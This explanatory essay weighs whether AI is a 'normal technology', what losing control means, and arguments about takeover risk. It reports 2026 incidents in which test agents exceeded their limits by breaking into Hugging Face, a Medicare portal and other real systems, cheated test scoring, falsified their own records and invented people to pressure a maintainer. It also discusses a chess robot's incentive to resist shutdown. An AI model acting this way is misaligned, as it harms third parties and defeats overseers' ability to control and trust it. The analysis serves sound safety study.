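Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) study of 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, in 139 countries, finds an average of 41 years.

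Countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, also finds that countries have caught up with one another three times as fast in their use of technologies developed since 1925 as in their use of earlier ones. Better transport and communications make this plausible, but the data exaggerate the change in adoption times. A researcher working in 2008 couldn't observe a delay of more than 25 years for something invented in 1983, because countries that would take longer hadn't adopted it yet.

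The 45-year average also includes many poor countries, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how long a rich country takes. It doesn't measure how much people use a technology after it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from intensity of use. Poor countries now get new technologies nearly as soon as rich ones do, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. The WIPO study estimates that developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

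People in most of the world had access to ChatGPT within months of its release, so the delay almost disappeared by the first measure, but AI's diffusion had barely begun by the second.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. Narayanan illustrates the stages in slides of the same title.

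| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Some people start using the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | People and organisations change what they do | Extreme personalisation |

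Different things limit the speed of each stage. Developers often need experience from real use to turn a model into a reliable product, because rare errors don't show up in tests. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, but its sister company Waymo didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations and regulators have good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Even when a product works, companies have to reorganise around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

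Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments and companies will usually have time to notice and correct problems. They think a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it great power. They therefore regard the risk of an AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe as speculative, and pay more attention to familiar problems such as inequality, job losses and concentrated power.

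They also want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or trying to steal a password. An email provider has more information, because it can see who is sending the message and how many copies have gone out. They oppose policies that would keep powerful models in a few hands, because they doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long and fear that a society that relied on them would be badly prepared if the limits failed. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

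A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that this argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Some who deny that AI is a normal technology still accept much of the policy. *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis as AI has improved. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI's effects would come over decades, "not months or years." His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, answered that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. The label "normal technology" is easy to misread, but the important disagreement is about how fast the effects will come.

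In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than progress in AI's capabilities does. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will remove these obstacles, and attribute that view to many heads of AI companies. Their definition is narrower than the usual one, because someone could expect AI to remove the obstacles and still believe that people are free not to build it.

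### The exchange with the authors of "AI 2027"

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that past limits on its use no longer matter. It argues that the history of electricity is a poor guide because an electric motor could not design a better motor or reorganise the factory.

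In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually before strong AGI, but that things would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

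Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger. They think developers would need continuing feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. *AI 2027* holds that automated research could produce strong AGI much sooner. Its authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 when the statement appeared.

Both groups thought AI might beat experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games on which AI improved so quickly in 2026. Yet neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A system that usually succeeds may occasionally fail badly, for example by booking a flight to the wrong city, and a high average score doesn't make up for that. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't regard high scores as evidence that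 AI can take over jobs. The other group agrees that there is a gap between test scores and practical ability but thinks it is smaller, at least for tests of AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. These conditions make their position easier to test than a general belief that change is always slow, but data on today's businesses can't settle the question because both groups expect gradual diffusion for now.

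### Trying AI and reorganising work around it

People began using AI very quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company announced 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million, about a tenth of the world's population, in October 2025. But someone who asks one question a week counts as a weekly user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which, by August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most of them used it only occasionally, so it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

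Companies have been slower. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys American firms about their use of AI. At first it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from under 4 percent in late 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to roughly 18 percent. Most of that increase came from the change of question, so the two series don't form a single trend. On the new question, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and Alex Tabarrok (2026, *AI and Employment*).

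At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took about ten years to go from a quarter of factory power to half. AI may be spreading faster, but the measures are very different. A firm counts as an AI user if it writes its advertisements with a chatbot, whereas the electricity figures count the motors that drove the machines.

Large companies have gone further. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37 percent. The answers are self-reported, and a firm may see higher costs before any benefit. Still, if wider use of agents had quickly changed how companies make money, that share should have risen.

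Programming is a harder test for the view that new technology spreads slowly, because programmers adopted AI early and deliver their work electronically. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The projects with Cursor produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more automatic warnings about possible faults, and the extra complexity slowed later work.

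Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to make, check that it works and persuade people to use it, so someone who writes code faster may end up with more code waiting for review.

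These early results fit two explanations. Software firms may still be doing the equivalent of putting an electric motor where the steam engine had been, or AI may have little more to offer. If the first is right, firms that redesign their work around AI should pull ahead of firms that only give their staff the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in June 2026 that AI would not replace software engineers, according to *At a glance*, a list of their writings. That is a stronger claim than slow diffusion, because firms might take twenty years to reorganise and then employ far fewer engineers.

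### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

Much of the delay in electrification came from factories that were too expensive to replace. This cause of delay is much weaker for AI, which runs in distant data centres and reaches people through computers they already own. Old software, professional licences, contracts and legal liability may slow adoption instead, but a new company can avoid some of these, just as a new factory in the 1920s didn't need overhead shafts. The speed of adoption may therefore depend less on how fast old companies change than on how fast new ones take their customers.

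AI may also speed up its own spread. It can connect a hospital's old records to a new system, or teach employees to use that system. If AI became as reliable as a good remote worker, a company could give it an existing job without redesigning the work first. The studies of programmers can't rule this out, since they measure tools that people have to direct and check, but they do show that doing one part of the work much faster isn't enough.

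AI companies hardly have to wait for diffusion. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code when only about a fifth of American firms used AI for anything. If AI can speed up AI research, it can do so even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it, though slow adoption may reduce the revenue that pays for more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improvements inside a laboratory can't remove the obstacles outside it. This is a good reply to a forecast of sudden economic change, but not to a fear about what a powerful system might do inside the laboratory or after escaping from it. OpenAI's agents, for instance, attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Both groups recognise a related danger in the joint statement, where they say that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

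### Which fears slow diffusion answers

Slow diffusion is a strong answer to the fear that most people will lose their jobs within a year or two of some breakthrough. Companies would have to find the tasks that AI can do, trust it with them and reorganise the remaining work, which would give workers time to retrain or move. Slow diffusion is also a good reason to doubt forecasts that the whole economy will suddenly start growing several times faster.

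Slow national adoption is less reassuring for particular groups of workers, because the change can still be sudden for them. AT&T took more than half a century to replace its telephone operators with automatic switches, but in any one city the change came almost at once. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that young women who entered the workforce after the change got other jobs. Women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women to be in worse-paid work, or out of work, ten years later.

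Some dangers don't depend on wide use. Only one country had the atomic bomb when the United States first tested one on 16 July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima 21 days later. A terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon wouldn't have to wait for companies to adopt AI either. Slow diffusion could even make misuse worse, because an attacker can start using a new model within days, while a hospital may take years to replace vulnerable software. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt AI sooner, and *AI 2027* agrees that the spread of AI can help defenders.

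Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from dangers that build up gradually. A bank might take twenty years to hand its lending decisions to AI, confirming that each step worked. By the end, few of its employees might know how to make the decisions themselves, and switching the system off could stop the bank from lending.

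## What it means for technology to be out of control

People use "out of control" for at least three situations, and a technology can be in one without being in the others. For example, a bank that can no longer lend money without its AI has lost control in one sense, even if the program does exactly what the managers want.

| Situation | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen consequences: people use a technology without knowing what it will lead to | Could anyone have expected the result from what people knew at the time? |
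| Entrenchment: people know the consequences but can no longer change course | What would a change cost, and would anyone pay that price in time? |
| Unauthorised action: a machine acts against its operators' instructions | What did the operators ask for and allow, and what did the machine do? |

In the debate about AI, loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems or the wider process that produces them. An unforeseen consequence or an unauthorised action does not count as loss of control if people can still correct it afterwards.

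### Consequences nobody foresaw

In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators. Earlier coolants were poisonous or flammable, and leaks had killed people in their homes. CFCs seemed harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Midgley could hardly have known this, because in 1928 nobody had worked out how the ozone layer forms.

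Langdon Winner thought such surprises were typical of modern technology. In *Autonomous Technology*, he argued that inventions always do more than their makers intend. He added that makers don't intend the harmful side effects but rarely plan to prevent them.

But lack of foresight is a weak sense of "out of control", because it applies to nearly everything people do. A government that changes a tax or builds a road can't foresee all the effects. It matters more whether people can act once they discover the effects, as they did with CFCs. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, chemical companies developed substitutes, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

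Some consequences arrive too quickly for that. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why serious accidents happen in plants full of safety devices. He named two conditions:

- Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot immediately understand.
- Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in.

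Perrow expected systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations, to have an occasional serious accident however careful their operators were. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent. A dam is fairly simple, though tightly coupled. Universities are complex, but a problem in one department rarely brings down the rest because the departments are loosely coupled.

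His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and each decision made sense given that the operators couldn't see how the faults were combining.

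The political scientist Todd La Porte and his colleagues replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and fast-moving, yet have good safety records because their staff constantly train and check one another. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, since people can call almost any system complex after it has failed. And the accident at Three Mile Island was partly foreseeable. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

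### Courses that people can no longer change

Midgley had also discovered, in 1921, that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. This time the danger was easier to foresee. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and the following year doctors told a federal conference that exhaust fumes might harm the public. A government committee still found no good reason for a ban. Over the next fifty years, car makers designed engines that needed the fuel, and oil companies built refineries to supply it.

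David Collingridge used leaded petrol to illustrate his dilemma, in which people learn a technology's effects only after it has become hard to change. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and did not finish until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The case fits only half of the dilemma. People in the 1920s had warnings but no proof, and the companies that made the additive paid for much of the later research. In the early period, then, some people may see the danger but be unable to convince those who would have to act.

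The case also shows that changing course can become easier. American car makers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to reduce other kinds of pollution, and lead ruins the converters, so the car makers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose faults show up early and are easy to correct, even if another option might bring greater benefits. This is good advice when a choice exists, but a company whose rivals take the riskier option may be unable to follow it.

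### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how entrenchment could happen with AI. In its scenario, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government because these no longer depend on them. No machine rebels, and every AI system may do what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions depend on human work. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. About 60 percent of American output pays for labour. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

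If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which are funded by sources such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Anyone who kept people in charge would tend to lose to rivals who did not.

People might see this coming and still fail to stop it, because solving one problem can create another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This protects their incomes for now, but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer relies on their work for tax revenue.

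Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people remain rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

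The scenario explains well how a harmful course could continue without anyone wanting it, but the claim that the loss would be permanent has less support. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. So a government can keep serving its citizens even when it has another source of income. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly answer that Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers, but this means that no existing country provides a test of their argument.

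*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does depend on AI improving until it can replace people in almost all work, and on competition being strong enough that those who hold back lose out. It does not require progress to accelerate, because the same pressures would operate if AI improved slowly.

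One proposed way to detect a loss of control is to measure AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. A company could also test itself by running a department without AI for a week. Most firms would probably pass today, since only about a fifth of American firms use AI at all. In Collingridge's terms, this is the early period, when a technology is easy to change but nobody can prove that change is necessary.

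### Two kinds of autonomy

Most people who hear that AI might get out of control probably picture a machine that acts against its operators. Johnson and Verdicchio think the word "autonomous" encourages this fear because it has two meanings. An autonomous person can choose how to act, which is why others hold her responsible. A program may be called autonomous only because it gathers data through sensors, or because its programmer can't predict exactly what it will do. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense, and so was AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which made moves that surprised its developers.

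Someone who confuses the two meanings may imagine that an autonomous machine has free will and interests of its own, and conclude that programming can't keep it under control. Johnson and Verdicchio find this mistake in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a chapter by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. When someone tries to unplug it, it kills the person, because it can't play while switched off and nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also breaks into computers and robs banks, since computing power and money for chess books would improve its game.

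Johnson and Verdicchio object that Omohundro writes about a chess robot's "goal" and "drive" as if these were the same as a person's. They ask who put the knife in its hand. The robot can't stab anyone unless it has an arm that can handle a knife, sensors that can find the victim and software that connects the sensors to the arm.

A defender of Omohundro can reply that the argument doesn't require the robot to want anything. A chess program will give up its queen if it calculates that this leads to a win, and nobody needs to suppose that it has free will.

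Suppose a robot gets one point for every game it wins, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If it stays on, it will win N more games. If it lets someone unplug it, it will win none. If it resists, and has a probability p of succeeding, its expected score is pN. Suppose also that its designers subtract c points for harming a person. The robot will then resist if

pN > c

With 1,000 wins to come (N) and an even chance of success (p), pN is 500, so a penalty of 100 points won't prevent the attack. But if the robot counts only the game in progress, N is at most 1, and a penalty of one point is enough to prevent it.

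The objection about free will therefore does not address the main argument. That argument does, however, assume that the robot plans far ahead, can predict how being unplugged would affect its score, and can choose actions other than chess moves. An ordinary chess program meets none of these conditions, so Omohundro is wrong to say without qualification that the robot "will become a killer".

The question about the knife is a good one, because what a machine can do depends on what people connect it to. But Johnson and Verdicchio add that people might instead give the robot tools for acquiring such skills, which is much closer to how present-day AI agents work. Developers give these agents general abilities, such as writing and running programs, and can't list in advance everything the agents might do with those abilities.

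### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI meant the agents to stay off the internet, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But they found ways to get online and to exchange messages, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test was scored so that they could pass it by cheating. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. These numbers are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to read most of the records.

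OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products and without the system it used elsewhere to monitor agents' written reasoning. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

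Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. By then agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'* describes an earlier case, from June, in which an OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on medicine spending. When it could not get them, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Nobody had asked it to break into anything. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

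OpenAI was running the agent without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and the portal had a weakness that the Australian government had not found. The agent was not stopped because nobody noticed the break-in, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates to 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing old runs, but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

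OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models' task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could get online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment.

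The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. It published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems before the website's automatic security removed it. An experimental model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review.

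The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive people nor told them not to. According to OpenAI, the instructions did specify which networks belonged to the exercise.

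### Who put the knife in the robot's hand?

Some commentators thought headlines about rogue AI missed the point. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told PBS that OpenAI had built agents able to carry out cyberattacks and then given them an impossible task. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the science news service Scimex (2026) that "the real story is economics, geopolitics and governance."

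There is good evidence that people's choices mattered. OpenAI later repeated its test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in public and found, by its own measurement, that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. AISI chose to allow internet access, and Anthropic failed to check whether its agents had it. Johnson and Verdicchio's question about the knife has fairly specific answers in these cases.

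But the incidents are strong evidence against the claim that machines only do what people direct. OpenAI did not direct its agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was probably outside their task, and then took part. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into another firm was clearly not an acceptable method.

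The Medicare breach is an even clearer case, because the agent's task was ordinary research. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence, since its models were told to attack something and given false information about where they were. AISI is also unsure how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Johnson and Verdicchio could point out that they accept badly bounded AI can escape human control. The incidents fit that concession well but make the criticism of Omohundro less convincing. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money because it needed a phone number to continue its task, much as the chess robot robs banks to pay for books. Some OpenAI agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

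Anthropic says it saw no model pursue a goal of its own. This answers the fear of a machine with a will, but it is less reassuring about the danger Omohundro describes, because the robot in his example pursues only the goal it was built for, playing chess.

The agents differed from his robot in other ways. Some OpenAI agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical, and Anthropic's experimental model gave up its task. Training had evidently put some weight on avoiding harm, though not enough to be reliable. The agents also worked to complete their tasks, not to stay switched on. However, METR found that some had falsified small parts of their own records to fool the system they thought would score them. An agent that can do this might also hide its actions from the people who are supposed to stop it.

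Perrow's theory explains part of what happened at OpenAI. The agents found connections between systems that engineers had treated as separate, and worked too quickly for staff to follow without automatic monitoring. As at Three Mile Island, somebody had seen an earlier warning that did not reach the people who needed it. But the valve at Three Mile Island stuck by chance, whereas the agents were searching for weaknesses. Engineers can sometimes accept a combination of faults that is very unlikely to occur by accident, but they can't rely on those odds when hundreds of agents are looking for it.

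None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the test or deliberately tried to escape. The people in charge could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, and OpenAI isolated the model that had done most of the damage. But AISI took up to three days to find out, OpenAI almost two months in the Medicare case, and Anthropic about three months in its earliest case. By the time of the Australian inquiry, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more.

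## Which warnings need these assumptions, and what believing them does

A warning about AI may depend on the picture of technology that the critics attack. To check, a reader can remove the assumptions of autonomy, inevitability and acceleration from the warning one at a time and see how much of the argument is left. Inevitability here means that people will build dangerous AI whatever anyone decides.

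### Bostrom and Carlsmith

Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* starts from two claims about minds. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not value what people value. The second, which Omohundro's chess robot illustrates, is that machines with very different goals would still find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. A machine with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take control from people, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

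Neither claim is about how technology develops. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that acts autonomously, but it doesn't require technology itself to develop autonomously. It also doesn't require superintelligence to be inevitable, because he asks what would happen if people built one.

Acceleration matters more. Bostrom thinks one project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and that this depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes long before the rival begins. If it takes ten years, the rival stays only six months behind and has systems that are nearly as good. Without acceleration, a takeover by a single machine is much less likely, but several projects could still build machines with the wrong goals.

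The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a rough probability of happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
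| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This continues until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects | 95% |

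Multiplied together, these give about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

The numbers are one person's judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. If every step had a probability of 90 percent, the total would be 53 percent. But the list is useful for testing assumptions. If strong incentives to build such AI were certain, the second probability would be 100 percent and the total would rise only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. If laws or public opposition weakened the incentives enough to halve that probability, the total would halve too. If slower progress reduced the first probability to 30 percent, the total would be about 2.4 percent by 2070, although some of the risk would only be delayed.

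### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base the warning in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on how engineers make modern AI. Engineers train a very large network until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't tell from the result what it will aim at in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, but left them also enjoying sweeteners that provide none. They argue that a superintelligence with similarly unexpected aims would use the world's materials and energy to pursue them, killing people as a side effect, and that nobody would get a second try.

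The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, so it doesn't imply that anyone will build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent this through a treaty that puts large collections of AI chips under international supervision. People who ask for a halt have to believe that one is possible, so two of the most alarmed writers on AI reject the idea that its development is inevitable. The founders of Mechanize say it is inevitable, and they want full automation sooner.

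Slower progress would weaken the book's argument without refuting it. The argument requires that methods which work on weaker AI fail on AI strong enough to kill everyone. If AI improved slowly, engineers would have many intermediate systems to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a machine too weak to defeat humans has a reason to behave well, so tests on it could mislead engineers however much time they had. Whether that is true depends on how trained machines behave, which we can't learn from the history of bicycles or nuclear power. The certainty in the title is harder to defend, since every step of the argument would have to be nearly certain too.

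### Two warnings from the AI industry

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all the leading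 developers together.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But by one count that thezvi quotes, there were 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, only about 4 percent of the three companies' combined staff. The low share doesn't mean that the rest disagreed, because a petition doesn't measure the views of people who don't sign it.

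In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good way to reduce the danger. If automation didn't speed up AI progress, most of the reason for the letter would disappear. They still think the government should prepare, as long as it chooses measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is reasonable, because people can want the option to slow down without being sure they will need it.

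The letter also depends on a weak form of the claim that technology is autonomous, namely that no single company can set the pace. If each company could safely slow down by itself, it would need international tools much less. Johnson and Verdicchio advise us to look at the people behind the technology, and some of those people, who signed the letter, report that rivals limit what they can decide. They risk little by signing, so their report is not conclusive, but it is better evidence of the pressure they feel than an outsider's guess.

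Nate Soares thinks the letter is too mild. The signers hope that extra time would let people develop security measures and strengthen oversight. In comments that thezvi reprints, Soares objects that these efforts would be futile against a machine that is rapidly improving itself. He and the signers agree that progress may accelerate, but disagree about what would help if it did.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers)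 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The first reason fails if progress isn't accelerating, and Epoch's index showed no clear change of pace up to September. The second doesn't depend on acceleration, because agents that already ignore their limits will do more harm as they become more capable. Slower improvement would only push back his deadline.

Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees, and Anthropic committed itself to this alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He says he does not want companies to stop training models.

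| Warning | If people can steer technology | If dangerous AI is not inevitable | If progress doesn't accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Little changes, because the argument is about machines | It still applies if people build a superintelligence | Takeover by a single project is much less likely |
| Carlsmith's six steps | Little changes, unless people use that power to hold back | The probability falls as incentives weaken | The same steps could happen later |
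| Yudkowsky and Soares | Little changes | It still applies, and their treaty depends on this | Engineers have more time to learn from weaker AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Joint tools are less necessary | The request makes sense only in this case | The main reason disappears |
| Amodei's September essay | Companies need less coordination | The plan makes sense only in this case | One of the two reasons disappears |

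None of the five warnings depends on the assumption of inevitability, and the two from 2026 would be pointless if that assumption were true. They depend much more on the assumption of acceleration.

### How speed changes the danger

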